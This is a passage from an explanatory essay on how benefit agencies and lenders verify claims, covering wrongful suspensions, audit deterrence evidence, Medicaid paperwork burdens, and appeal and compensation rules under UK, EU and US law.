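HMRC suspended payments before hearing from claimants. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would lose £44.95 for each week of suspension. For trips to most European countries, HMRC also sent claimants a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the first rollout.

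The share of wrongful suspensions is uncertain. From October HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants to pass. But it also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been eligible. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot cases HMRC judged ineligible were overturned on appeal.

HMRC's count at the end of November 2025 implied that 63% of the suspended claimants were eligible, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. In January 2026 the head of HMRC told a parliamentary committee that the figure was at least 71%, and in March he lowered it to about 60%. The National Audit Office's summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a much smaller number, "over 8000". This matches the 8,829 people in the table and leaves out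 those who also lost their payments but were later cleared through payroll records.

HMRC restored and backdated the payments of eligible claimants. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. It estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million. When it resumed the scheme in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start, gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, and started with at most 50 new cases a week.

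### Unequal exposure to audits

Errors are more common for people whose lives the data fit poorly. About 800 of the claimants in HMRC's first rollout lived in Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, which leaves no record of their return. Restoring the payroll check does little for self-employed people, since the payroll system doesn't cover them. The Detail reports that self-employed people and those on benefits made up most of the cases.

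In their 2025 article *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't use race to select audits. It doesn't record race either, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers.

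The study doesn't measure how often audits of Black taxpayers end in a wrong finding, but unequal audit rates can lead to unequal harm even if the audits are equally accurate. Suppose the IRS audits 1% of truthful people in one group and 3% in another, and wrongly penalises 5% of the truthful people it audits. It then wrongly penalises 5 in every 10,000 truthful people in the first group and 15 in the second. An audit can also harm people it clears, for example by delaying a refund they need for rent.

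Trying to audit fewer truthful people can widen the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing which claimants of the credit to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but minimising the share of audits that found nothing wrong tended to raise those rates. An agency that judges its audits by how often they find any error will choose returns with a near-certain small error over returns with a less certain large one, and different people may make the two kinds of error. The share of audits that find nothing is therefore a poor measure of fairness on its own.

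### What scandals leave unmeasured

These cases are well documented because they went badly. Journalists, courts and auditors have less reason to investigate a system that rarely penalises truthful people, so the cases are not a reliable guide to how common such failures are. They do show how failures happen, and that some continued for years after people had pointed them out.

As a partial comparison, HMRC found fraud or error in about 50% of its other, routine Child Benefit enquiries and about 40% of its earlier routine enquiries into tax credits. So roughly half or more of the people it investigated had done nothing wrong, even in programmes that caused no scandal. What happens to people during an enquiry may matter as much as how accurately the agency selects them.

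Of these cases, HMRC's pilot comes closest to a system with a measured low error rate. It began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, so we can estimate the share of all eligible people the check harmed. HMRC wrongly suspended payments to 1,411 of them, or about 0.7%. Without the payroll check, the figure would have been about 1%. Yet 39% of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible, because only about 1.1% of the sample turned out to be ineligible. The example of 10,000 claimants shows the same effect.

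If HMRC applied the pilot's procedure to all 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit, it would find about 77,000 ineligible claims and wrongly suspend payments to about 49,000 families (0.7%).

We can't tell from the pilot how many ineligible people the check missed, because HMRC investigated only claimants flagged using travel records. It could find out by investigating a random sample of the other 195,738. Suppose it checked 1,000 of them and found that 10 lived abroad and were ineligible. That would imply about 1,960 missed cases, a detection rate of about 53% and a false-flag ratio of about 0.013. The IRS already audits some taxpayers at random, and Elzayn and colleagues used those audits to compare ways of selecting returns. Random audits burden some truthful people, but without them an agency has evidence only about people it already suspected.

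## How people respond to checks and penalties

An agency that audits people at random learns how many of them lie, but the audits may also change what those people do next. The condition for deterrence, pΔ ≥ D, assumes that people know the detection probability and the stakes, and that only the product of the two affects their choice. Experiments with taxpayers, phone users and laboratory participants test some of these assumptions. The condition also assumes that truthful people can easily show they qualify, which recent changes to US health insurance test.

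### Announced audits in Denmark

The best evidence on announced audits comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and left the other half unaudited. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received a letter threatening an audit. Because of this random choice, any systematic difference between what they and the others then reported must come from the letters.

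Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised the income people reported for themselves, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People therefore respond to p when an authority tells them what it is. The letters didn't change the penalty for evasion, so the experiment can't show how people respond to Δ.

The audits also found that evasion depends heavily on who reports the income. Third parties such as employers and banks report 95% of Danish income directly to the tax authority. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for that income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. At those rates, people evade tax on about 2% of all income.

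A taxpayer who hides a salary that her employer has already reported is almost certain to be caught. According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, the researchers attribute low evasion in rich countries mainly to the difficulty of hiding such income, not to a moral reluctance to cheat. People with a lot of self-reported income may differ from salaried people in other ways, so detection may not explain the whole difference in evasion between the two groups. But the letters were sent to people at random, and their results also support the detection explanation.

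### What people learn from an audit

The models end with the audit, but taxpayers file again the next year, and being audited can change what they expect from another audit.

In *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) used tax records to follow about 7,500 self-employed people in the United States. The audits were ordinary ones, for which the tax authority had chosen returns partly because they looked risky. For the version published in 2020, they had the risk scores behind those choices, which help separate the effect of an audit from the reasons for it. They estimated that audits raised taxable income by about 15% a year later.

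That average combines two opposite responses. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* estimates that people who had to pay more tax after the audit reported 64% more income the following year than they would have without an audit, while people who owed nothing more reported about 15% less.

Some of the people who owed nothing more had probably hidden income that the auditor missed, which gave them reason to think the risk was smaller than they had feared. Others may have assumed that the authority wouldn't come back soon. Both responses fit the condition pΔ ≥ D, with a lower p than before. But an honest shopkeeper might have learned that she could safely claim expenses she used to leave out, which would lower her reported income without any evasion. The estimates can't separate these people, because an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the return was honest or the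 income was well hidden.

The drop matters for a decision maker whose audits mostly find nothing. If both groups would have reported the same average income without an audit, auditing raises later reports overall only if more than 19% of audits (15/(15 + 64)) lead to extra tax. When equal auditing works as intended, nearly all audited people are truthful, so far fewer than 19% of audits find anything. The decision maker could limit the problem by restating the audit rate every year, since people who know they face the same 25% chance again have less reason to lower their reports.

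*The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (2021), which examines ordinary audits in Italy, points out that people who know they were picked at random for a research audit learn little about the usual audit rate. They may therefore respond differently than they would to an ordinary audit.

The effect of an audit also depends on how it is conducted. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on later compliance, while audits by mail, which are cheaper and increasingly common, sometimes reduced it. A taxpayer who satisfies an auditor by mailing two receipts may conclude that the authority can't find out much. An agency that moved its budget from visits to letters could therefore carry out more audits and still lead people to believe they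 are less likely to be caught.

### Certainty and severity

Becker's case for severe penalties assumes that halving either the chance of punishment (p) or the penalty (Δ) and doubling the other leaves deterrence unchanged. Criminologists commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this would mean that offenders like taking risks.

Other explanations don't involve a taste for risk. People may not know the penalty, may care little about a fine that would arrive two years later, or may treat a very small chance of detection as zero. In the loan example, a 20% chance of detection with stakes of 2 is just enough to stop the applicant from faking her assets, and so is a 4% chance with stakes of 10. But if she ignores any risk below 5%, only the first policy deters her.

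People could also make the opposite mistake. If the applicant treated a 4% chance as 8%, the harsh policy would deter her twice as much as the formula predicts, and the lender could check even less often. We can't tell from the condition alone which mistake is more common.

Evidence about burglars may not apply to someone filling in a loan form at home, who has time to look up the penalty and think about it. A lender could test this directly by telling one random group of applicants about the mild policy and another about the harsh one. If only the product of the audit chance and the penalty mattered, the same share of each group would fake. The Danish experiment comes close to half of this design, because it varied the chance of an audit but held the penalty fixed.

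### Wrongful penalties in the laboratory

In two laboratory studies, Rizzolli and Stanca tested whether wrongful penalties and missed offences weaken deterrence equally, as the standard theory predicts. Participants chose whether to steal from others, and the researchers varied how likely the system was to punish an innocent participant or miss a thief. Both errors weakened deterrence significantly, but wrongful penalties weakened it more.

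Rizzolli and Stanca found that differences in the expected gain from stealing explained the whole asymmetry, once they allowed for how people value money. They found no sign that a sense of injustice contributed, as it could if people see no point in obeying a system that punishes the innocent.

Suppose a person has $100, could steal $44 and would pay a fine of $64 if convicted. Suppose also that money is worth the square root of its amount to her, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A wrongful fine takes her from $100 to $36, a loss of 10 − 6 = 4 in value to her. The same fine on a successful thief takes her from $144 to $80, a loss of about 3.1. The fine hurts the honest person more because she has no stolen money. In this example, each extra percentage point of wrongful convictions therefore weakens deterrence by about 30% more than an extra point of missed thefts.

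False flags thus weaken deterrence somewhat more than the condition (1 − α)pΔ ≥ D suggests, though probably not enough to justify every safeguard on those grounds. In an earlier example, a stricter standard of evidence spared 3 truthful applicants in every 100 checked but let 10 more liars in every 100 escape. That change would improve deterrence only if a false flag weakened it more than three times as much as a missed lie. The main reason for the stricter standard is still that false flags harm truthful people.

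The experiments involved money, whereas someone who is falsely flagged may lose a licence, a job or a place to live. Rizzolli and Tremewan list three further experiments on judicial errors from 2013 to 2015. They designed their own to cover non-monetary penalties, which they say had not been tested before. Outside the laboratory, most people have little idea how often a check goes wrong. False flags can weaken deterrence only through what people believe about them, so a scandal in the news may affect behaviour more than the true error rate does.

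### Responses to a scoring rule

People also respond to the decision rule itself, even when nobody checks what they do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured this in a field experiment in Kenya. Lenders there base loan limits on records of how people use their phones, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their limit. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Several lenders restricted lending after borrowers manipulated their systems, which also hurt honest borrowers.

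The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded phone use and paid rewards based on it. Average weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan, about $4.80. In the first stage, the app offered participants simple rules at random, such as a payment for each outgoing call in a week or each text message received. The responses showed how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much call lengths varied.

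People also differed greatly in how easily they could change their habits. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it easier, but most of the variation had no visible cause. A lender's D therefore varies across people even for a single feature, which makes it hard to find one detection probability that deters everyone at a reasonable cost.

Björkegren and colleagues then used these costs to build scoring rules that anticipate manipulation. In a simple version, a rule pays β for each unit of a feature, and changing the feature by x units costs cx²/2. A person gains most by choosing

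x = β/c.

Suppose a decision rule gives two features the same weight, β = 2, and c measures how hard each feature is to change. Someone then changes a feature with c = 4 by half a unit and a feature with c = 1 by two units. The designer can predict the larger change and give that feature less weight. The resulting rule fits the original data slightly worse than a standard one but works better once people react to it.

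In the second stage, the app offered rewards for resembling a particular type of person. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, from phone use, that the participant was a high earner. Rules that anticipated manipulation classified people more accurately than standard rules. When the researchers revealed how the rules worked, the standard rules lost 17% of their predictive performance on average, and those that anticipated manipulation lost 6%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that moving from fully secret rules to fully public ones would reduce performance by less than 8% if the designer used the best rule in each case.

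This is encouraging for decision makers who would rather redesign a rule than check claims. Nobody in the experiment faced an audit or a penalty, and people responded to how hard it was to fake a feature much as the theory predicts. But the features that remain in a redesigned rule are often the ones applicants find hardest to change, even honestly. For example, a rejected borrower can't do much with advice to vary the length of her calls more.

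People can also misunderstand the rule they are responding to. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much weight an algorithm gives to each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Its user studies support this, and its theory shows that the mistakes can either help or harm the firm. A loan applicant who overestimates the weight given to the credential may earn it when faking her assets would have been easier. Another who overestimates the weight given to income may fake that instead, and a bank that had concentrated its checks on assets because they are the easiest to fake would miss her.

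### When truthful people have to prove that they qualify

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, honest applicants stay away only when the expected loss from false flags exceeds the value of approval. In practice, honest people can also drop out, or lose what they already have, because they can't supply proof in the required form. The clearest evidence of this comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

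In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to enforce a work requirement in Medicaid. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work 20 hours a week, take part in another approved activity or qualify for an exemption. Unless the state could use its own records to exempt them, they had to file a report online every month, and they lost coverage if they failed to comply for three months in a year. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (Sommers, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that 18,000 adults had lost coverage by the time a federal judge halted the policy in spring 2019. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research and advocacy group that opposes such rules, says this was one in four of those subject to the requirement.

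A 2019 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by News From The States, found that more than 95% of the people targeted by the rule already met the requirement or should have been exempt. About 69,000 people had to report or ask for an exemption. If the same share held among them, at most about 3,500 were ineligible, so at least 14,500 of the 18,000 people who lost coverage were eligible.

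The requirement also did not lead more people to work. The 2019 analysis found no significant change in employment, and the later survey by Sommers and colleagues of 2,706 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states found no gain. Because so many people were already working or exempt, few could have changed their behaviour. Many also didn't know what was required of them. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, 33% of adults aged 30 to 49 with Medicaid or subsidised private coverage had heard nothing about the policy, and nearly half the target population was unsure whether it applied to them.

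*The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* cites an estimate that coverage among Arkansans of that age fell by more than 10 percentage points compared with other states and age groups. The paper attributes part of the fall to trouble with the reporting system, lack of internet access and mistaken beliefs about who qualified.

The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank that supports work requirements, argues that they could make Medicaid more affordable and direct it towards the most vulnerable patients. Removing people who could work but don't would serve that aim. But a reporting rule removes people who fail to report correctly, and illness or an unstable job can make someone both more vulnerable and worse at paperwork.

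### Georgia's new applicants

Georgia applied the same kind of rule to people who weren't yet covered. From July 2023, its Pathways programme offered Medicaid to more low-income adults if they could document 80 hours a month of work, study or community service. According to BMJ Group's *Findings from Georgia suggest program goals have not yet been met* (2025), a study in *The BMJ* found no change in coverage or the uninsured rate in the first year compared with states that had not expanded Medicaid. South Dakota expanded Medicaid in the same month without a work requirement, and ScienceBlog reports that its coverage rose by 11.7 percentage points relative to Georgia's. Employment didn't rise in either state compared with others.

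More than 110,000 people asked Georgia to consider them for the programme. Only 5% enrolled, and the state turned down about half for not reporting an activity or not doing enough of one, according to the radio station KDSJ. These figures don't separate people who worked but couldn't document it from people who didn't work enough, so they don't show how many eligible applicants Georgia rejected. The comparison with South Dakota shows the combined effect of a narrower rule and the burden of proving compliance.

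Verification also used up much of the programme's money. The US Government Accountability Office (2025) reviewed the administrative spending. Georgia spent $54.2 million on administration and $26.2 million on health care between 2021 and the middle of 2025, according to WABE's *Changes coming to Georgia's work requirement Medicaid 'Pathways' program*, so about two-thirds of the money went on administration. That share should fall, since the state was on track to spend $6 million on administration in the 2025 fiscal year. But enrolment had reached 7,463 by May 2025, against a forecast of more than 25,000 for the first full year. Georgia later let participants report their activities once a year instead of every month, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia extends Medicaid work requirement program to 2026*.

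### Harm without a fine or an accusation

Arkansas treated missing proof as a failure to qualify. It fined nobody for missing a report and didn't need to accuse anyone of lying. The false-flag ratio α would leave out people who missed reports, because the state never found that they had manipulated anything.

Document requirements can harm truthful applicants more than false flags do. In the first lending example, a truthful applicant had a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and losing 2, an average loss of 0.02. If the bank instead required documents that 20% of truthful applicants couldn't produce, and approval was worth 1, the average loss would be 0.2. Removing every penalty from the bank's contracts wouldn't reduce that loss.

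Paperwork can also weaken deterrence. Suppose it costs an honest applicant k to assemble her documents, while someone who forges them avoids the effort. Honesty is now worth k less, and the bank needs

pΔ ≥ D + k.

With D at 0.4, Δ at 2 and k at 0.1, the required detection probability rises from 20% to 25%. If the forger faces the same effort, k cancels out and everyone bears the burden. A demand for proof therefore makes sense only when providing it takes truthful people much less effort than it takes liars.

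### The federal requirement in late 2026

A 2025 federal law extends the Medicaid work requirement to 44 states from 1 January 2027, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Unless the law excludes them, adults aged 19 to 64 must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, at least half-time study, or a minimum income. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, tells states to search their own data before asking anyone for documents. If the data are inconclusive, the person has 30 days to respond. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), people can generally rely on their own declaration only once during a continuous period of enrolment, and must provide documents after that.

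Nebraska introduced its Medicaid work reporting requirement early, applying it to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and existing members from 1 July. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it. Of the members who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had not supplied the information the state requested. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category that may include more people with missing paperwork.

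The 92% figure doesn't measure how many eligible people lost coverage, since someone who doesn't work has little reason to send in a form. The state estimated that 60% to 72% of members probably already met the requirement, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. The early data support searching records first. Among 2,449 people who kept their coverage because of a qualifying activity, 97% qualified through an income of at least $580 a month, which a state can often find in wage records. Wage records are less helpful for people who do unpaid community service or are paid in cash.

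CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and 3.1 to 3.3 million a year after that (The Washington Times, 2026). But on 13 November 2026, it offered states a transition period until 30 June 2027. States that accept must still assess whether people meet the work requirement but won't reject or remove anyone solely for failing it. States have until 11 December to decide, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) notes that the delay will temporarily protect many people who can't navigate the process.

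States could use the delay to measure the harm the rule would cause. A state could list everyone the rule would have removed and interview a random sample to find out how many were working or exempt. If 60 of 100 people in the sample qualified, the state would know it needed to fix the process before July.

### Which assumptions hold up

The argument for severe penalties depends on people weighing a small chance of a large loss. In Denmark, people reported more income when they were told an audit was more likely, which supports part of this argument. The finding doesn't support the claim that a lender can cut the chance of detection to 1% and compensate with a larger penalty.

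Announced audits can change behaviour, but only if people hear about them. The Danish tax authority wrote to taxpayers individually, while a third of the Arkansans surveyed had never heard of a rule that could end their insurance. The 15% fall in reported income among audited taxpayers who owed nothing more seems to weaken the assumption that audits don't change how truthful people behave.

False flags weaken deterrence, as those who favour more checks and smaller penalties argue, and the laboratory results suggest that the usual formula slightly understates this effect. But they assume that truthful people are harmed only when they are wrongly flagged. More checks may mean more forms, and in Arkansas thousands of eligible people lost coverage because of the forms alone. Checking against existing records avoids much of this burden.

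Evidence from Kenya supports redesigning the rule. People there manipulated the features that were easiest to change, and a rule that accounted for how hard each feature was to change held up better. There is less evidence for subsidizing recourse. When the US state of Georgia offered health insurance to people who worked, employment didn't rise, but the state didn't pay for training, transport or childcare, which might have made working easier.

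## Who sets the penalty and what must happen before it is imposed

Arkansas and Georgia each wrote a reporting rule, judged who had met it and denied coverage to those who hadn't. The bank in the audit models has similar control over its applicants, and researchers disagree about whether this is a problem when the bank acts only in its own interest. That depends on how often its checks accuse truthful people and who bears the harm when they do. Reviewing a penalty before it takes effect can also limit the harm.

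### Why models disagree about self-interested auditors

*Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* concludes that audits by a selfish bank benefit the population as much as audits by a public-spirited one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a selfish firm does far more harm to truthful people than a planner would.

Both results can be right because audits in the 2023 model never flag a truthful person. Without false flags, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's planner would choose the maximum penalty too.

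The disagreement also requires someone other than the firm to bear the harm. Suppose a law made the firm pay truthful people a share s of the harm its false flags do to them. The firm's payoff would then be

1 − (qα + c)D/Δ − sκqαDΔ/2,

where q is the qualified share of the population, c is the cost of detection and κqαDΔ/2 is, as before, the total harm to truthful people. This is highest at the planner's penalty divided by √s, unless the legal cap is lower. In the earlier example, the planner chose Δ = 2.83 and the cap was 10. For a population of 10,000, the firm would choose:

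| Share of the harm that the firm pays | Stakes (Δ) | Detection probability | Truthful people flagged | Total harm to them before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% or less | 10 | 4% | 20 | 500 |
| 25% | 5.7 | 7% | 35 | 283 |
| 50% | 4 | 10% | 50 | 200 |
| 100% | 2.83 | 14% | 71 | 141 |

A firm that fully compensates its victims makes the same choice as the planner. A firm that pays 8% or less of that amount keeps the maximum penalty, so token compensation would help victims slightly without changing the firm's policy.

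Selfish decision makers can also do harm without accusing anyone. The bank that Chen and colleagues describe, for example, withholds recourse plans that would have helped applicants improve.

A public body may also give errors the wrong weight. Cofone and Strandburg's working draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, gives the example of an elected judge who worries more about the damage to her reputation if she releases a defendant than about the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily. A benefit agency whose minister praises it for the money it recovers could make a similar mistake. Cofone and Strandburg add that decision makers may exaggerate the danger of people gaming a rule to justify secrecy. Secrecy makes it harder for someone to contest a false flag.

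### Review and appeal as a second check

The agency that flagged 180 liars and 490 truthful people among 10,000 claimants could review every flag before penalising anyone, or review a case only when the claimant appeals. Suppose that under either procedure, a review clears 80% of the truthful people and 5% of the liars whose cases it covers, and that 30% of the flagged truthful people and 10% of the flagged liars would appeal.

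| | No review | Review of every flag | Review on appeal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars still flagged | 180 | 171 | 179 |
| Truthful people still flagged | 490 | 98 | 372 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | 73% | 36% | 68% |
| Reviews needed | 0 | 670 | 165 |

Reviewing every flag spares 392 truthful people from a penalty, and appeals spare about 118. Appeals require slightly fewer reviews per truthful person cleared, because truthful people are more likely to appeal. But appeals don't help someone who never opens the letter or is too ill to answer it. An agency that counted only successful appeals would also miss most of its errors.

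At £100 per review, reviewing every flag costs the agency £67,000, or about £171 for each truthful person it clears. If 20% of claimants lied instead of 2%, the agency would flag 1,800 liars and 400 truthful people, and would need about seven reviews to clear each truthful person. Clearing a truthful person therefore costs less when fewer people lie.

Nine liars also escape the penalty because of the review, so a liar's chance of a penalty falls from 90% to 85.5%. For someone whose only honest option is not to claim, the agency can restore deterrence by raising the stakes by about 5%, for example from 2 to 2.11. An agency that checks only some claims could instead check about 5% more of them. Even with the higher stakes, the 98 truthful people still flagged after the review would lose about 206 in total, compared with 980 for the 490 originally flagged.

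The review weakens deterrence much less for people who could qualify honestly, because it also lowers a truthful claimant's risk of a penalty from 5% to 1%. The gap between a liar's risk and a truthful claimant's shrinks only from 85 percentage points to 84.5, and raising the stakes by 0.6% offsets this. If the review cleared fewer than about 4.4% of the liars, it would strengthen deterrence for people who could qualify honestly.

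These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise most of the first check's mistakes. If half of the 490 false flags come from a faulty record that the reviewer also trusts, she clears only 196 truthful people, and 63% of those still flagged are innocent instead of 36%.

A review that comes after the penalty can return the money, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund three months before it concluded that he had been eligible.

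### Correction, intent and compensation

The mildest response to a false report is to correct it and decide based on the true facts. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that when an audit only inspects and corrects, the decision maker has no penalty to set. This removes the temptation to threaten too harsh a penalty, but it raises the detection probability the lender needs from 20% to 40%.

Correction is much better for someone who made an honest mistake, because she may still qualify with the right figure. If an applicant typed £32,000 instead of £23,000 and the loan requires at least £20,000, the bank can fix the number and approve her.

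The bank could fine only people it can show lied on purpose. Suppose it denies the loan whenever it finds a false report, and adds a fine of 2 if it also finds intent. Suppose also that it can prove intent for half of the liars it catches, but wrongly finds intent in 2% of the truthful people it flags. The average liar it catches loses 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so a 20% detection probability is still enough to deter lying. The average truthful person it flags loses 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.04 instead of 2.

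This works only if investigators can recognise intent. If liars learned to make their lies look like typing errors, the bank might prove intent for only 10% of those it caught. Δ would then fall to 1.2 and the required detection probability would rise to 33%. Proving intent also takes more work than proving that a number is wrong.

Compensation makes the decision maker bear some of the harm, but only for mistakes that are discovered. In the appeals example, 118 of the 490 truthful people (24%) clear their names. If the same share of a firm's false flags were discovered and the firm fully compensated the people affected, it would bear only 24% of the harm. The firm in the first table would then choose a Δ of about 5.8, twice the planner's.

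A firm that decides its own appeals also has a reason to reject them, since each one it upholds costs it money. An outside reviewer would not have that reason, and could re-examine a random sample of closed cases, estimate how many false flags were never appealed, and charge the firm for those as well.

Having to pay compensation may affect a public agency less than a private company, because taxpayers fund the payments and the officials who chose the policy lose nothing. HMRC's payments for its Child Benefit errors, for example, were far too small compared with the scheme's estimated savings to change an official's decision.

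### Automated decisions and credit scores in the EU

Laws in Europe and the United States mostly regulate notice, human involvement and appeals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

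SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just because a bank sends the rejection letter. Courts must still decide how much a lender has to rely on a score before the rule applies.

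A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after which a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data, and that supplying a complex formula is not enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is close to the recourse plan that the bank in Chen and colleagues' paper would rather withhold. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

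These rights help people find and challenge false flags, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. But the GDPR doesn't limit how often the human reviewer may be wrong. It gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, so a company that follows the rules and still accuses the wrong person may owe her nothing.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers must state how accurate these systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and tell the people affected about the system's use. These duties address errors that staff might otherwise approve without noticing, but the Act doesn't cap the rate of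 false flags or the penalties that follow from them.

The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A lender's scoring model is therefore high-risk, but a separate program that flags forged payslips may not be. Mistakes by either one could lead the lender to refuse an applicant's loan. The benefits category has no such exception, and it covers systems that authorities use to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

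These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 by amending the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one reason was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

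Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefit agency could therefore use an old system until then without complying. A private lender could do so indefinitely, which gives it a reason not to make major improvements.

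The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office fine operators of the systems it supervises. The fines go into the EU's general budget, so although they may make companies more careful, they don't compensate people the systems harm.

### The UK's 2025 law on public-sector fraud

The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives the government new powers to find and penalise fraud. The powers to verify benefit eligibility through banks, and provisions for an independent review of those powers, came into force in early February 2026 under the Commencement No. 1 Regulations (2025).

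The bank checks are mainly aimed at lies and mistakes that the government would otherwise miss. DWP, the UK's benefits department, already compares claims with tax records of earnings, but it said in a factsheet issued while the law was still a bill that it relied on claimants to report savings and time abroad. The checks cover Universal Credit, Pension Credit and new-style Employment and Support Allowance, and may extend to some linked accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Bank Account Checks Could Reach Pensioners' and Claimants' Linked Accounts* (2026).

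A bank balance shows how much money is in an account, but not always whose it is. A claimant who looks after her mother's savings could appear to have too much money to qualify. As with HMRC's travel records, the harm depends on whether officials ask her about the money before they stop her payments.

The Act also created civil penalties for fraud against public bodies in England and Wales. The Cabinet Office's *Public Sector Fraud Authority Civil Penalties Code of Practice* (2026) explains how officers of the Public Sector Fraud Authority, a government counter-fraud body, impose them. Officers must distinguish fraud, which requires dishonesty, from errors by claimants or officials, and they can't impose a fraud penalty for an honest mistake. They can impose one for a failed fraud, basing the amount on an estimate of what the fraud would have gained.

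Before imposing a penalty, the officer sends a notice of intent, and the accused person can respond. After the decision, she can ask for an internal review by a more senior officer, who may uphold the penalty, change its amount or cancel it. She can appeal to an independent tribunal only after this review. An independent reviewer also examines how the authority uses its powers and reports to Parliament through a minister.

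The steps give an accused person several chances to correct a false flag, but she has to take them in order, and the authority that accused her carries out the first review. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means fraud must be more likely than not. In the benefit example, 64% of the 269 people still flagged after a full review had lied. An officer who treated that statistic as enough proof would penalise all 269, including the 98 who had told the truth. The requirement to show dishonesty should protect many of those 98, provided that officers look for evidence of dishonesty in each case.

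The code covers only penalties that the Public Sector Fraud Authority imposes, so it doesn't govern what DWP does after a bank check. DWP's further powers to gather information and to search and seize will start at different times between 2026–27 and 2028–29, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). She said the Act should bring taxpayers £2.1 billion over five years, but gave no estimate of how many truthful people it would wrongly flag.

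### Due process and credit notices in the United States

The US Constitution bars governments from taking people's property without due process, and courts treat benefits someone already receives as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a full hearing beforehand, partly because the recipient could respond in writing first and get a hearing later.

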